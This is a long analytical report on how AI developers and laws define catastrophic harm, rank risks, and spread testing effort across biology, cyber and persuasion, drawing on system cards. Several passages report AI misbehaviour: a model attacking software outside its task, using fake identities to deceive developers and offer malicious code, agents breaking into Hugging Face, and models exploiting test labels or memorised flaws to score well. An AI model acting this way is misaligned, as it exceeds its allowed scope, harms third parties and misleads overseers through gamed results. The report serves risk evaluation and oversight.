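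The expected cost also depends on the period over which losses are counted. A seizure of power may cost nothing on the first day, and Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the full economic effect takes decades. If the annual loss grew steadily for 30 years and the economy otherwise stayed the same size, the total would be about $75 trillion. A campaign that raised the chance of breakdown by 0.1 percentage points would then have an expected cost of $75 billion over the 30 years, but less than $0.2 billion in the first year.

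It would be inconsistent to reject this calculation just because it multiplies a guess by an enormous loss, since Righetti's estimate of deaths from engineered viruses does something similar. However, the path from a persuasive chatbot to the end of American democracy has no list of steps like his that specialists could check one at a time. The 20% figure also comes largely from countries that gained democracy, many of which had little in common with the United States, and the effect of losing democracy may not simply be the reverse of gaining it.

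A more basic problem is that GDP leaves out most of what people value about governing themselves. If new rulers abolished elections but built ports and GDP rose by 5%, the end of democracy would be counted as a benefit. If the sceptics are right that democracy has little effect on growth, the calculated loss would be close to zero, even though people might still risk their lives to get democracy back.

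### Using these estimates before a release

These studies show that persuasion can cause deaths or losses above either kind of cutoff. They are much less useful to a developer who must decide next month whether to release a new model.

Evidence of this kind comes after the harm. The first draft of the Rwanda study appeared 15 years after the genocide. The first version of the COVID-19 study came out much faster, in 2020, but it still required records of people who had died. Both studies also relied on chance differences in who was exposed, which came from a hill in the path of a radio signal in one case and the hour at which people turn on the television in the other. If a chatbot becomes available everywhere on the same day, there may be no comparable group of people who couldn't use it.

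The same message can also do much more harm in some places than in others. RTLM's listeners had a government that encouraged killing, and militias ready to organise it. Full reception had only about half as much effect on violence in communes where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary education was six percentage points higher. Danning cites research finding that Nazi radio propaganda increased denunciations of Jews in places with a history of antisemitism but backfired where antisemitism had been low. A test on paid volunteers in a peaceful country could miss a danger that appears only in a country close to war.

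A developer can still learn from Rwanda which requests to test. Besides spreading hatred, RTLM told people that the authorities would protect the killers, and it sometimes broadcast the names and locations of people to attack. Evaluators can check whether a model would write such material, or translate it into languages in which its safeguards may be weaker. The results would show how readily the model helps, but evaluators could not convert them into a number of deaths.

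The COVID-19 study comes closest to suggesting a test with a measurable result. Researchers could describe an imaginary outbreak to volunteers, randomly assign some to talk to a model that plays down the danger, and ask everyone when they would start avoiding crowds. They would explain the deception afterwards, as Akbulut and colleagues did. If the model delayed precautions by three days on average, epidemiologists could estimate how many extra deaths the delay would cause in a particular epidemic. That estimate would depend heavily on the disease they assumed, and people don't always do what they say they will. But a developer could compare the delay across models without first agreeing on how many deaths each day of delay would cause.

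## How does the ranking change when the same events are scored differently?

Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mining became safer by one measure and more dangerous by another. Deaths per million tons of coal fell 63%, from 1.15 to 0.42, while deaths per thousand miners rose 35%, from 1.33 to about 1.8. Crouch and Wilson presented the two trends in a 1982 book on risk analysis, and Laird used them in *Risk Assessment and Occupational Health* to argue that choosing a measure is partly a choice of values.

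The same deaths can be scored as a total or per miner. Between 1950 and 1970, the total fell in US coal mining but the rate per miner rose. *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, the official series from the US mine safety regulator, MSHA, records 643 deaths among 483,239 miners in 1950 and 260 among 144,480 in 1970. New machinery had allowed mines to produce slightly more coal with 70% fewer workers, but deaths fell by only 60%, so the average remaining miner was more likely to die at work.

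The trend also depends on which years are compared. Deaths per thousand miners fell from 1.78 in 1951 to 1.27 in 1971, so moving both ends of the comparison by one year reverses the trend. Single years are erratic because one explosion can kill dozens of people. Five-year averages are steadier, and they rose from 1.44 in 1950–54 to 1.76 in 1966–70. The risk to each miner therefore increased, but by 22% rather than 35%.

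Crouch and Wilson thought that deaths per ton suited the national point of view, since the country needed a certain amount of coal, while a labour leader might care more about deaths per worker. They wanted analysts to present both figures and let the decision-maker choose. Laird replied that the method doesn't ensure that an analyst will think of every way to present the data. He also objected to the word "national", because it makes the danger to miners look like the concern of a special interest.

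Slovic (1999), in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, argues that danger is real but risk is "socially constructed", and that risk assessment always blends science with judgement. The coal case supports the more modest claim that people can agree on the number of deaths and still disagree about whether mining became safer. They may have good reason to use different measures, such as deaths per ton for a government comparing coal with other fuels and deaths per miner for a man deciding whether to work in a mine.

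### Three invented events

The same problem arises when people compare AI risks. Suppose that three events happen in the same year:

- **A pathogen release.** A terrorist makes a pathogen with expert-level help from a model and releases it once. It kills 60 people and destroys $0.3 billion of property. The terrorist could not have found equivalent help elsewhere.
- **A malware outbreak.** A model acting without human oversight releases a self-spreading program that wipes data around the world. It costs $10 billion, about as much as the White House's estimate for NotPetya, and hurts nobody.
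- **A covert campaign.** A group uses a model to write messages for thousands of fake accounts and swings a close election. No investigator can attribute a death or any loss of property to the campaign.

SB 53 defines a foreseeable risk rather than a past event, so applying it here requires assuming that the developer could have foreseen each event and that its model contributed materially. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act has the same casualty and property figures as AGORA's text of SB 53, so the two laws give the same results. For OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm, the table again uses the lowest values that fit the plurals, with "thousands" of people as 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" of dollars as $200 billion.

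| Rule | Pathogen release | Malware outbreak | Covert campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Qualifies: 60 deaths, against a cutoff of more than 50 casualties | Qualifies if more than $1 billion of the loss is property | Does not qualify |
| RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Does not qualify |
| OpenAI's severe-harm definition | Does not qualify: 3% of the death cutoff | Does not qualify: 5% of the dollar cutoff | Does not qualify |
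| EU Code of Practice | Covered as CBRN | Covered as cyber offence | Covered as harmful manipulation |

Two of the three events qualify under the state laws and none under OpenAI's definition, while the EU's list covers the type of danger behind all three. The campaign meets none of the casualty or dollar thresholds, and it still wouldn't if the group had changed the results of ten elections.

The malware outbreak qualifies under California's threshold only if enough of the $10 billion loss is property rather than lost business. If most companies restore their data from backups and only $0.8 billion of the loss is property, the outbreak does not qualify.

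If doctors saved ten of the pathogen's 60 victims, the release would probably still qualify under SB 53, because those ten would count as seriously injured. It would fall below the cutoff in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which counts only deaths.

On the assumptions above, the developer would have to report the pathogen release or the malware outbreak to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, but would not have to report the covert campaign.

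The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting its framework and plans to involve outside organisations, so OpenAI's row may change. If the new version lowered the dollar cutoff from hundreds of billions to $5 billion, the malware outbreak would qualify for the same amount of damage.

### From passing a test to a ranking

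A threshold determines which events qualify but not which qualifying event is worse. Ranking the three events by deaths puts the pathogen release first, with the other two tied at zero. Ranking them by dollars puts the malware outbreak first, the pathogen release second and the campaign last.

Combining deaths and property damage into one score requires a dollar value for each death. At Righetti's figure of $8.75 million, the 60 deaths count as $525 million. Adding the property damage brings the pathogen release to about $0.8 billion, less than a tenth of the cost of the malware outbreak. The release would rank first only if the analyst valued each life at more than about $162 million. That is outside the usual range, well above the $20 million implied by California's two cutoffs and above even the $100 million implied by OpenAI's.

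Someone who cares about how the harm is distributed might still disagree. If all 60 victims lived in a town of 3,000, the release killed one resident in 50. If the $10 billion fell evenly on the American population, it would cost each person about $30. Laird argues that conventional risk assessment is biased towards society-wide totals because it grew out of cost-benefit analysis, which is meant to maximize total net benefit. Large risks to a few people then get less attention, as the risk to the miners did.

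The campaign comes last or joint last in all these rankings because the example assumes that nobody can attribute a death or a loss to it. Laird's advice on workplace chemicals is useful for such gaps in evidence. When someone says there is no evidence that a substance is dangerous, Laird suggests asking whether there is any evidence that it is safe.

The campaign's rank also changes if the analyst counts possible later losses. Suppose the election was for the American presidency. By the disputed estimate given earlier, losing democracy would eventually cost the country about $5 trillion a year. If the winner had a 0.2% chance of ending democracy, the expected loss would be $10 billion a year, equal to the one-time cost of the malware outbreak. Any higher chance would move the campaign from last place to first.

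### Scoring dangers instead of events

A developer choosing what to test has to consider how likely each event is as well as how much harm it would do. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of a deliberate epidemic that kills 10,000 people and a 50% chance of a cyber attack that costs $10 billion. These probabilities are also invented.

The epidemic causes 1% × 10,000 = 100 expected deaths a year. The cyber attack causes 50% × $10 billion = $5 billion of expected losses a year. The two are equal when

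value of a life = $5 billion ÷ 100 = $50 million

Cyber therefore ranks first unless the analyst values a life at more than $50 million. Official American values are far lower. Under guidance quoted by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2017), analysts should use a central value of $4.8 million in 1990 dollars, or roughly $12 million at today's consumer prices. At that value, 100 deaths count as $1.2 billion, about a quarter of the expected cyber loss.

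If the rates implied by the two sets of cutoffs are used as prices, cyber ranks first under California's rate, which is below the break-even value, and biology ranks first under OpenAI's, which is above it. Probably nobody at OpenAI or in the California legislature chose these rates deliberately.

### Adding a rare pandemic

Suppose the example also includes the worst case, a 0.1% chance each year of a deliberate pandemic that kills 10 million people. This adds 10,000 expected deaths a year, which brings the total for biology to 10,100. Cyber now ranks first only if the analyst values a life at less than about $500,000. At any of the official values, biology moves ahead of cyber, and at $8.75 million per life the expected biological harm is about $88 billion a year.

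| Method of scoring | Biology, per year | Cyber, per year | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths, without the pandemic | 100 | 0 | Biology |
| Expected dollars, with a life at $8.75 million, without the pandemic | $0.9 billion | $5 billion | Cyber |
| Expected dollars, with a life at $100 million, without the pandemic | $10 billion | $5 billion | Biology |
| Expected dollars, with a life at $8.75 million, with the pandemic | $88 billion | $5 billion | Biology |
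| Chance of an event above California's cutoffs, with the pandemic | About 1.1% | 50%, if enough of the loss is property | Cyber |
| Chance of an event above OpenAI's cutoffs, with the pandemic | About 1.1% | 0% | Biology |

The last two rows score each risk only by how likely an event is to pass the cutoff, without putting a dollar value on a life. This is a natural measure for a company whose duties depend on that cutoff. Cyber's score falls from far above biology's under California's cutoffs to zero under OpenAI's, although the expected cyber loss is $5 billion a year in both cases.

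The reversal holds even if a rare disaster is added to cyber as well as biology, at least at these probabilities. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of a cyber attack that blacks out a large part of the United States and costs $1 trillion. That adds $1 billion a year to the cyber total, raising it from $5 billion to $6 billion. To match biology's $88 billion at the same probability, the attack would have to cost about $83 trillion, most of what the world economy produces in a year.

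Biology could overtake the original cyber figure in dollars even if the analyst gave every death a value of zero. A pandemic that killed 10 million people would also damage the economy, and if that damage exceeded $5 trillion, its expected cost would be more than $5 billion a year, enough to put biology ahead. COVID-19 cost trillions of dollars.

This ranking depends on the assumed 0.1% annual chance of the pandemic. At $8.75 million per life, biology stays ahead of the $5 billion cyber loss unless the true chance is below about 0.005%, or one in 21,000 a year. As with Righetti's estimates, decades without a pandemic would do little to settle which probability is right. Ten years of these hypothetical risks would produce about five cyber attacks on average, with a roughly 90% chance of no deliberate epidemic of either size. Ranking the risks by how often they occurred in that period would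 put cyber first, even though its expected harm is much smaller.

### Should anyone put a price on a life?

Some people would object to the calculation whatever its result. Laird recounts an argument by Bogen, a writer on regulation, that putting an explicit price on a life could gradually make people callous, and that the price would then fall. Others think that treating life as sacred is valuable in itself, and that open calculation may weaken that attitude. Laird adds that refusing to price a life does not mean giving it infinite value.

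These are serious objections to publishing a price for a life, but a developer with one free team of testers must still decide whether the team works on epidemics or malware. If it chooses malware in the example without the pandemic, solely because of expected harm, it has valued a life at less than $50 million. Publishing the figure it uses would at least let other people object to it.

The ranking also depends on whether every death counts equally. Some people give more weight to risks imposed on others than to risks that people accept. The distinction can be hard to draw, since a miner who stays in a dangerous job may have no other way to earn a living. But someone infected in a deliberate epidemic clearly did not accept the risk, while a company that ignored security updates for two years accepted some risk to its own systems. At $8.75 million per life, counting each epidemic death about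 six times would put biology first again without adding the pandemic.

Some comparisons come out the same under all these choices. A pandemic that kills 10 million people and destroys $20 billion of property is worse than the $10 billion malware outbreak in deaths, in dollars and in any sensible combination of the two. The order changes only when one danger is worse in one unit and the other is worse in another, or when people disagree about the probabilities. The examples here use round numbers chosen to make such changes easy to see. They show that a ranking can depend on the scoring method, but not whether biology or cyber should rank higher in reality. Deciding that would take defensible probabilities for both, and also an argument for the measure. Even a perfect count of deaths in the mines could not provide that argument.

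## Where does testing effort go?

AI developers rarely publish how much they spend on testing each danger, so outsiders have to infer it. The main evidence is the system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. A reader can count its tests in each risk domain, see which outside organisations took part, and check which results led the developer to restrict the model. These measures often conflict, partly because one test may take an hour of computer time and another, like the biology trial, eight weeks of work by 153 people.

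### Counting the tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is detailed enough for anyone to repeat a count of its tests. The table includes every evaluation OpenAI names in its assessment of dangerous capabilities. A set of questions counts as one test, however long it is. The count leaves out tests of whether Astra refuses harmful requests, because those measure safeguards rather than ability.

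| Risk domain | Tests that OpenAI ran | Tests that outside organisations ran |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 10: four on laboratory troubleshooting, four on predicting how proteins and viruses behave, and two that OpenAI is retiring | 7, by SecureBio |
| Cyber | 8: six automated benchmarks and two supervised attacks on real software | 3, by the security company Irregular |
| Automated AI research | 5 | 0 |
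| Persuasion and influence operations | 0 | 0 |
| Power concentration | 0 | 0 |

Biology has the most tests, with 17 against 11 for cyber. Cyber leads if questions are counted instead, because its six benchmarks contain about 1,400 challenges, while biology's four troubleshooting tests contain 646 questions. Biology leads again if the count includes another of its tests, in which Astra predicts how well 1,100 variants of a virus shell will package genetic material. There is no rule for whether each of those predictions should count as a question. Persuasion and power concentration have a count of zero under all three methods.

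The count also gives equal weight to tests that involve very different amounts of work. In one of the supervised cyber tests, OpenAI asked Astra to find unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and combine them into a working attack. Astra could use up to 64 helper agents and took 29 hours. Experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so Astra spent another 12 hours adapting the attack to the official release. This work and a set of 60 multiple-choice biology questions each count as one test.

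Question sets can be expensive to create because developers need to know how well people do on them. SecureBio recruited 36 virologists to take its troubleshooting test, and they averaged 22%. Astra scored 56%. OpenAI had 19 scientists with PhDs take a second test and 12 take a third. A developer can then reuse the test on every new model for very little money, so a long list of tests may mostly reflect spending in earlier years.

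Some of the listed tests are no longer very informative. OpenAI believes that two of the four troubleshooting tests may be saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the results to distinguish between them. In one of the tests it is retiring, a model had to work out which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. Some versions of the model exploited a label in the test's software containing the phrase "single_true", which showed that there was exactly one right answer.

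A similar problem affects ExploitBench, a cyber benchmark that tests whether models can turn known flaws in V8, Google's software for running JavaScript, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspects that its training data included some of the flaws. In one case, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it exploited a different one from memory. On a newer set of flaws, all disclosed after its training data ended, it succeeded 31.5% of the time.

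Even a working test can be hard to interpret when a model refuses to answer. Astra scored 63% on the 60 multiple-choice questions, or 90% if every refusal counts as correct. OpenAI treats 80% as a sign of "High" ability and uses the higher score as a cautious upper limit. Whether or not refusals count as correct, Astra fell short on one other troubleshooting test and passed the remaining two. It passed none of the four current tests for "Critical" biological ability, so OpenAI kept it at High in biology.

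### Anthropic tests influence operations without a threshold

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, the same month as Astra. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports two evaluations that cover influence operations. The first tests how the model responds to harmful requests over several messages, and Opus 5.5 did worse on influence operations than its predecessor, Opus 5. The second, an "agentic influence campaign evaluation", measures how well a model can plan and run a covert campaign. A separate set of tests covers election integrity.

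The campaign evaluation first appeared in the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a set of notes on that card, the model gets tools for posting on imitation social media platforms, where it must deal with moderators and people who push back. One of the two scenarios is a voter suppression campaign that uses astroturfing, in which an organised operation poses as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people.

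Anthropic runs this test on a "helpful-only" version of the model, one with reduced safety training, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. The helpful-only Opus 5.5 was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. The test is useful evidence about whether a model could do the work of a campaign's staff, but weaker evidence about harm, because the platforms are simulated and no real voter reads the posts.

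Anthropic regularly tests its models for persuasion, although its policy sets no threshold for it. It evaluated Opus 5 on running influence operations on its own, and introduced an election integrity test with conversations of several messages. It did the same kind of influence-operation testing on Mythos 5.1.

But the influence test's results have less effect than those in biology. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 could help people make known chemical or biological weapons but did not reach the company's threshold for novel ones. It released the model with the same expanded biological safeguards it had applied to two earlier models. No score on the influence test would lead to a similar decision under the company's policy.

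Anthropic also has no cyber threshold in that policy, yet it heavily restricts cyber tasks. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that most cybersecurity tasks sent to Opus 5.5 go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic plans to give verified security professionals broader access, and organisations can apply to a separate verification programme if the safeguards obstruct their biological research. The article lists safeguards for cyber, biology and attempts to copy the model, but none specifically for persuasion. A domain can evidently get strong safeguards without a threshold, but persuasion has so far received no comparable ones.

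Anthropic had many biology tests well before these models. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 covered ten kinds of evaluation for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, most of them about biology. They ranged from knowledge questions to trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the level of help its policy was meant to catch, so it released the model with stronger safeguards.

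### One study of people against many automated tests

A count of tests understates the visible effort Google DeepMind has put into manipulation. King describes nine studies that underlie the company's tests of Gemini 3 Pro, but they might appear as a single manipulation evaluation in a count like the one for Astra.

That would be misleading. If each of the 10,101 participants took half an hour and earned £10 an hour, their pay would total about £50,000. The researchers would also need to design the conversations, check the results and explain the deception afterwards. The time and pay rate are invented, but any realistic figures would make the studies far more expensive than asking a model 60 multiple-choice questions again.

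Cyber tests are easier to run in large numbers because a computer can often check the result. In ExploitGym, another of the benchmarks used on Astra, a model must break into a target and retrieve a secret code created for that attempt. A second AI system then checks that the model used the intended flaw. OpenAI can run 869 of these challenges without recruiting anyone. A persuasion test that measures whether people change their minds needs new participants each time, and so does a biology test that measures how much a model helps beginners in a laboratory.

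Google has published the materials needed to repeat its studies, which should reduce the effort for other researchers. King says the company will next study audio, video, images and AI agents. The studies do not cover manipulation on subjects such as terrorism and child safety, which Google tests separately, so even a complete list of manipulation tests would leave out some related work.

### Pages, figures and outside testers

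The length of a report is an even worse guide to testing effort than the number of tests. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi contrasts Anthropic's 150 pages on that model with Google's brief overview of its Gemini 3 Pro tests, which left out many results. In a later post, *GPT 5.5*, thezvi complains that OpenAI's reports are much shorter than Anthropic's. These differences mostly show how much each company chooses to disclose, and a short report may describe a large programme of testing.

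Comparing sections within one company's card is fairer. The main part of the Astra card, before the appendices on later products, has 56 figures. Of these, 35 cover whether Astra follows its developer's intentions and whether people could detect it if it did not. Six cover cyber abilities and four cover biological abilities, although OpenAI reports much of its biological testing in tables.

By this measure, misbehaviour by the model itself gets the most space, more than biology or cyber. One reason is that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test that tempts a model to attack computers outside its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra tried in none.

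Outside testing had a similar emphasis. SecureBio tested Astra's biological abilities and Irregular its cyber abilities. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, examined whether hidden instructions could hijack the model. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, studied deception, sabotage and related behaviour. Four private companies looked for ways around the safeguards. OpenAI names no outside organisation that tested Astra for persuasion or influence operations.

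Even when many groups test a model, some may not have enough time. Apollo's testing lasted three days, and it could see the model's reasoning on only two of them. The AISI also worked under time limits and did not complete its planned tests of whether people could monitor Astra during long tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR as outside evaluators, but readers can't tell from the names alone how many people or hours were involved.

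One of the AISI's tests shows that the boundaries between domains are uncertain too. The institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked open-source software projects unrelated to its task in 60 of 499 attempts when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

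During these attacks, Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and made genuine contributions to win their trust before offering malicious code. This is manipulation in the ordinary sense, but OpenAI reports the test under alignment, and a reader could reasonably count it as cyber. Other language models simulated all the developers. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, so the results may not predict what it would do outside one.

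The AISI has also studied persuasion on real people. Its researchers helped run the experiments in which AI models changed more minds than champion debaters did. The debaters alone were paid for about 450 hours of preparation, while the Astra test involved 999 simulated attempts and no participants. A simple count of the institute's projects would give the two equal weight.

### What followed when Astra became "Critical"

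A threshold matters most when a model crosses it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. On September 1, it confirmed that the model met the threshold. A model meets this threshold if it can either find unknown flaws and develop working attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

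The browser attack was part of OpenAI's evidence. In a second supervised test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find previously unknown flaws in a well-protected operating system and use one of them to gain full control, starting from an ordinary user's account.

Irregular's results were less clear. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's description of Astra matches the first of the two conditions, which requires success against "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI's own supervised tests covered only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI therefore had to use some judgement, and it seems to have chosen the more cautious option.

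The restrictions began before the final decision. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back larger training runs until August 28. It encrypted copies of Astra, limited who could use them and monitored all of the model's work with software tools. The incident and the new cyber rating both contributed to these measures, so they can't be attributed to the threshold alone.

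OpenAI then released Astra to the public with most of its advanced cyber abilities blocked. Verified defenders can get more access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write an attack that demonstrates a security flaw with the standard safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. OpenAI admits that the standard safeguards will sometimes obstruct legitimate work, so the Critical rating also makes Astra less useful to honest users.

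Crossing a threshold also creates more testing, because the developer has to check the new safeguards. OpenAI used automated attackers to search for ways around Astra's cyber and biological protections. One measured part of this work took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on the A100, a standard AI chip, which is almost 23 years on a single chip. That estimate excludes the computing used by the attacking models. The earlier table leaves out all of this work because it counts only tests of ability.

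OpenAI planned these protections around three cyber catastrophes: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, sabotage of critical infrastructure, and a breach of the international financial system with "multibillion-dollar consequences". A $5 billion loss would fit the last description, but it is only 2.5% of $200 billion, the lowest reading of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI therefore appears to guard against some cyber losses well below its official cutoff.

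### Work after release

System cards mainly describe what a developer does before release, but some of the most expensive work comes later. OpenAI scans all conversations with Astra using a fast system that checks whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cyber. If it does, a more capable system checks whether the answer is dangerous enough to block. OpenAI may also investigate the accounts of people who keep asking for dangerous help, and suspend or ban those accounts.

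This scanning system does not check for persuasion. A request for 500 fake comments about an election would normally pass the first stage because it has nothing to do with hacking or pathogens. Other safeguards might still stop it, including the model's refusal or a separate investigation by OpenAI staff.

Much of OpenAI's visible work on persuasion takes place in those investigations. To expose the Russian fake think tank and the other influence operations of 2026, the company's investigators had to connect accounts, trace articles across news sites and work out how far the messages had spread. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours this took. It could easily have taken more effort than running several cyber benchmarks, but the Astra card's count for persuasion would still be zero.

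Investigations after release can't fully replace tests before it, because they find only campaigns that have already started and left some trace on the company's systems. But they do show that a company may be working on a danger even when its system card has a zero for it, since the zero means only that no pre-release test of the model's ability was reported.

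## Do the units cause the imbalance?

Frameworks that define catastrophe in deaths and dollars aren't consistently the ones that leave out persuasion, so these units don't appear to be what keeps it out of testing. OpenAI, for example, tracked persuasion as a catastrophic risk in 2023, when it already defined catastrophe this way.

| Framework | Death and dollar figures? | Treatment of persuasion |
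|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Yes, though "many" deaths had no number | Tracked, with four risk levels |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes | Removed |
| OpenAI, May 2026 (for regulators) | Yes, as examples | Listed as a risk, without risk tiers |
| Google, September 2025 onward | No | Exploratory capability threshold |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No | No threshold, but regular tests |

OpenAI's three documents use the same two units but treat persuasion in three different ways. Google and Anthropic both avoid figures, but only Google set a threshold for persuasion. Five frameworks from three companies are a small sample, but they show that the units can't be the whole explanation for the imbalance.

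### How OpenAI graded persuasion in 2023

OpenAI's first framework graded a model by what level of human persuasion it could match at almost no cost. A "Low" model was about as persuasive as a low-quality article. A "Medium" model matched an opinion piece from a reputable news source or a conversation with a typical person. A "High" model matched a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A "Critical" model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

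Applying any of these levels did not require converting changes in people's beliefs into deaths or dollar losses. OpenAI chose its categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, and admitted that the levels were speculative.

AI models would probably exceed "Medium" on this scale today, because in later experiments they were much more persuasive than random members of the public. It is unclear whether they would reach "High", because nobody has compared them with a national political leader. This would have mattered under the 2023 rules, which allowed OpenAI to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "Medium" or lower.

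The 2025 version relaxed that rule and allowed the release of "High" models with adequate safeguards. OpenAI could therefore have kept persuasion in the framework without automatically blocking a very persuasive model.

### Which criteria does persuasion fail?

OpenAI introduced its five criteria for tracked categories in April 2025. It wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and pointed to its definition of severe harm, but it didn't say which criteria they fail.

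The **plausible** criterion requires only that someone can identify a causal path from the AI ability to severe harm. Persuasion meets it, since a model could help a government incite militias, as Rwanda's RTLM radio station did.

**Severe.** The path must lead to harm of the stated size. RTLM caused roughly 50,000 deaths by one disputed estimate, far more than "thousands". Persuasion can pass this criterion if OpenAI allows for other people's actions in both persuasion and biology. A sceptic could object that a chatbot alone would not have had RTLM's effect, because the station relied on armed militias and a government that encouraged killing. But a model that helps someone make a virus also leads to deaths only if that person builds and releases it.

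Persuasion has trouble meeting the **measurable** criterion. OpenAI wants tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm", and a 10-point shift on an attitude scale is weak evidence of whether a country will have a riot or a stolen election. There was also less evidence in April 2025, before the comparison with champion debaters and Google's nine manipulation studies. Biology's tests have a milder version of the same weakness, because a model can do well on written laboratory questions without helping a beginner much in the lab.

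The harm must be **net new**, meaning impossible with the tools of 2021. OpenAI counts an outcome as new if existing tools couldn't achieve it at the same scale or cost, or in the hands of the same kind of person, so persuasion could qualify even though propaganda is ancient. Cyber also relies on this broader definition, because the concern at OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold is a larger volume of existing kinds of attack. Whether persuasion qualifies depends on whether AI makes changing minds much cheaper. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that it did not yet do so, though later models have been more persuasive.

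Most persuasion doesn't meet the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, because its harm usually builds up slowly, its effects fade within months, and people can correct false beliefs. It could meet the criterion if a campaign helped someone take power and then abolish elections, which would be hard to reverse.

Persuasion's clearest difficulties are therefore with measurement and speed, not the size of the possible harm. Requiring all five criteria also works against any domain that is doubtful on several of them. If persuasion had an independent 80% chance of passing each criterion, it would have only a 33% chance of passing all five. If OpenAI found a unit that made persuasion certain to pass the severity criterion, that chance would rise to 41%, so persuasion would still probably fail.

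### Two domains that break the pattern

AI self-improvement, the ability of a model to speed up AI research, also has no death toll or dollar figure. Yet OpenAI made it a tracked category in the same version that dropped persuasion. OpenAI described the risk as plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, with severe consequences that were hard to predict. It evidently accepted that the danger was large enough without calculating deaths or dollars. Faster AI research arguably makes every other danger arrive sooner, including biological weapons. Persuasion can contribute to other dangers too, but less generally.

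Nuclear weapons, by contrast, meet the size condition but are too hard to study openly. OpenAI moved them to its "Research Categories" and promised to develop threat models and tests for them. These categories are for abilities that do not meet the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm.

OpenAI left persuasion out of both groups, although it would have fitted naturally into this one if measurement had been its only problem. OpenAI still studies one small part of persuasion, deception as a step in another attack, under "Long-range Autonomy", a research category that covers whether a model can carry out something like a cyber attack without human direction.

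OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, left persuasion to the company's other safeguards, including its rules on model behaviour. In the framework, OpenAI argued that many of the problems with persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". As examples, it gave its work with C2PA, which develops standards for recording where digital content came from, and its support for state laws on the same subject in Florida and California.

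Such records can help people recognise a forged video, but they would do little to limit persuasion in typed conversations like those in the British experiments. The most persuasive models there relied on many factual claims, which might change a voter's mind even if she knows she is talking to an AI.

### A lower cutoff with the same thresholds

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a figure of $1 billion, at least 200 times lower than the dollar figure in the *Preparedness Framework*. If these figures determined how capable a model must be before OpenAI acts, the capability thresholds should have fallen too.

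OpenAI sets three tiers each for cyber offence and CBRN. Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the older "High" and "Critical" thresholds almost word for word. When it published the document, OpenAI said it was applying relevant parts of its existing approach, which probably explains the similarity.

OpenAI includes a heading for manipulation among its risk tiers but defines no tiers under it. It calls its approach exploratory because this is a new area of risk, but it says the same of most of its loss-of-control tiers and still defined three. A model reaches the second loss-of-control tier, for instance, if it matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade several methods of detection. OpenAI could therefore have written a tentative scale for manipulation too, and it had already published one in 2023.

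The law may explain the difference better than the novelty of the risk does. California's definition of catastrophic risk and the EU's list both cover CBRN weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control, and OpenAI has tiers for these three categories. Only the EU's list includes manipulation. This evidence is circumstantial, and OpenAI's own explanation is that manipulation may be easier to deal with after release.

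### Google's threshold for manipulation

Google added its exploratory manipulation threshold in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, and kept it in version 3.1 of its framework.

Google's evaluators look for early warning signs that a model is approaching the threshold. If a model reaches it, Google must assess its safeguards and prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A review body must accept that case before Google can release the model externally. The same procedure applies to the CBRN and cyber thresholds.

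Google's approach shows that a company can take the speed of harm into account and still test for manipulation. Google agrees with OpenAI that manipulation usually does harm more slowly, and it thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse of manipulative models. But it uses these points only to argue against very expensive measures to stop people stealing the model, whereas OpenAI made immediate or irreversible harm a condition for tracking a danger.

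Google's example is limited evidence because Google calls the research "nascent" and says the threshold may change substantially. Anthropic's policy also shows that a definition without figures is not enough to produce a threshold.

### Other reasons to test persuasion less

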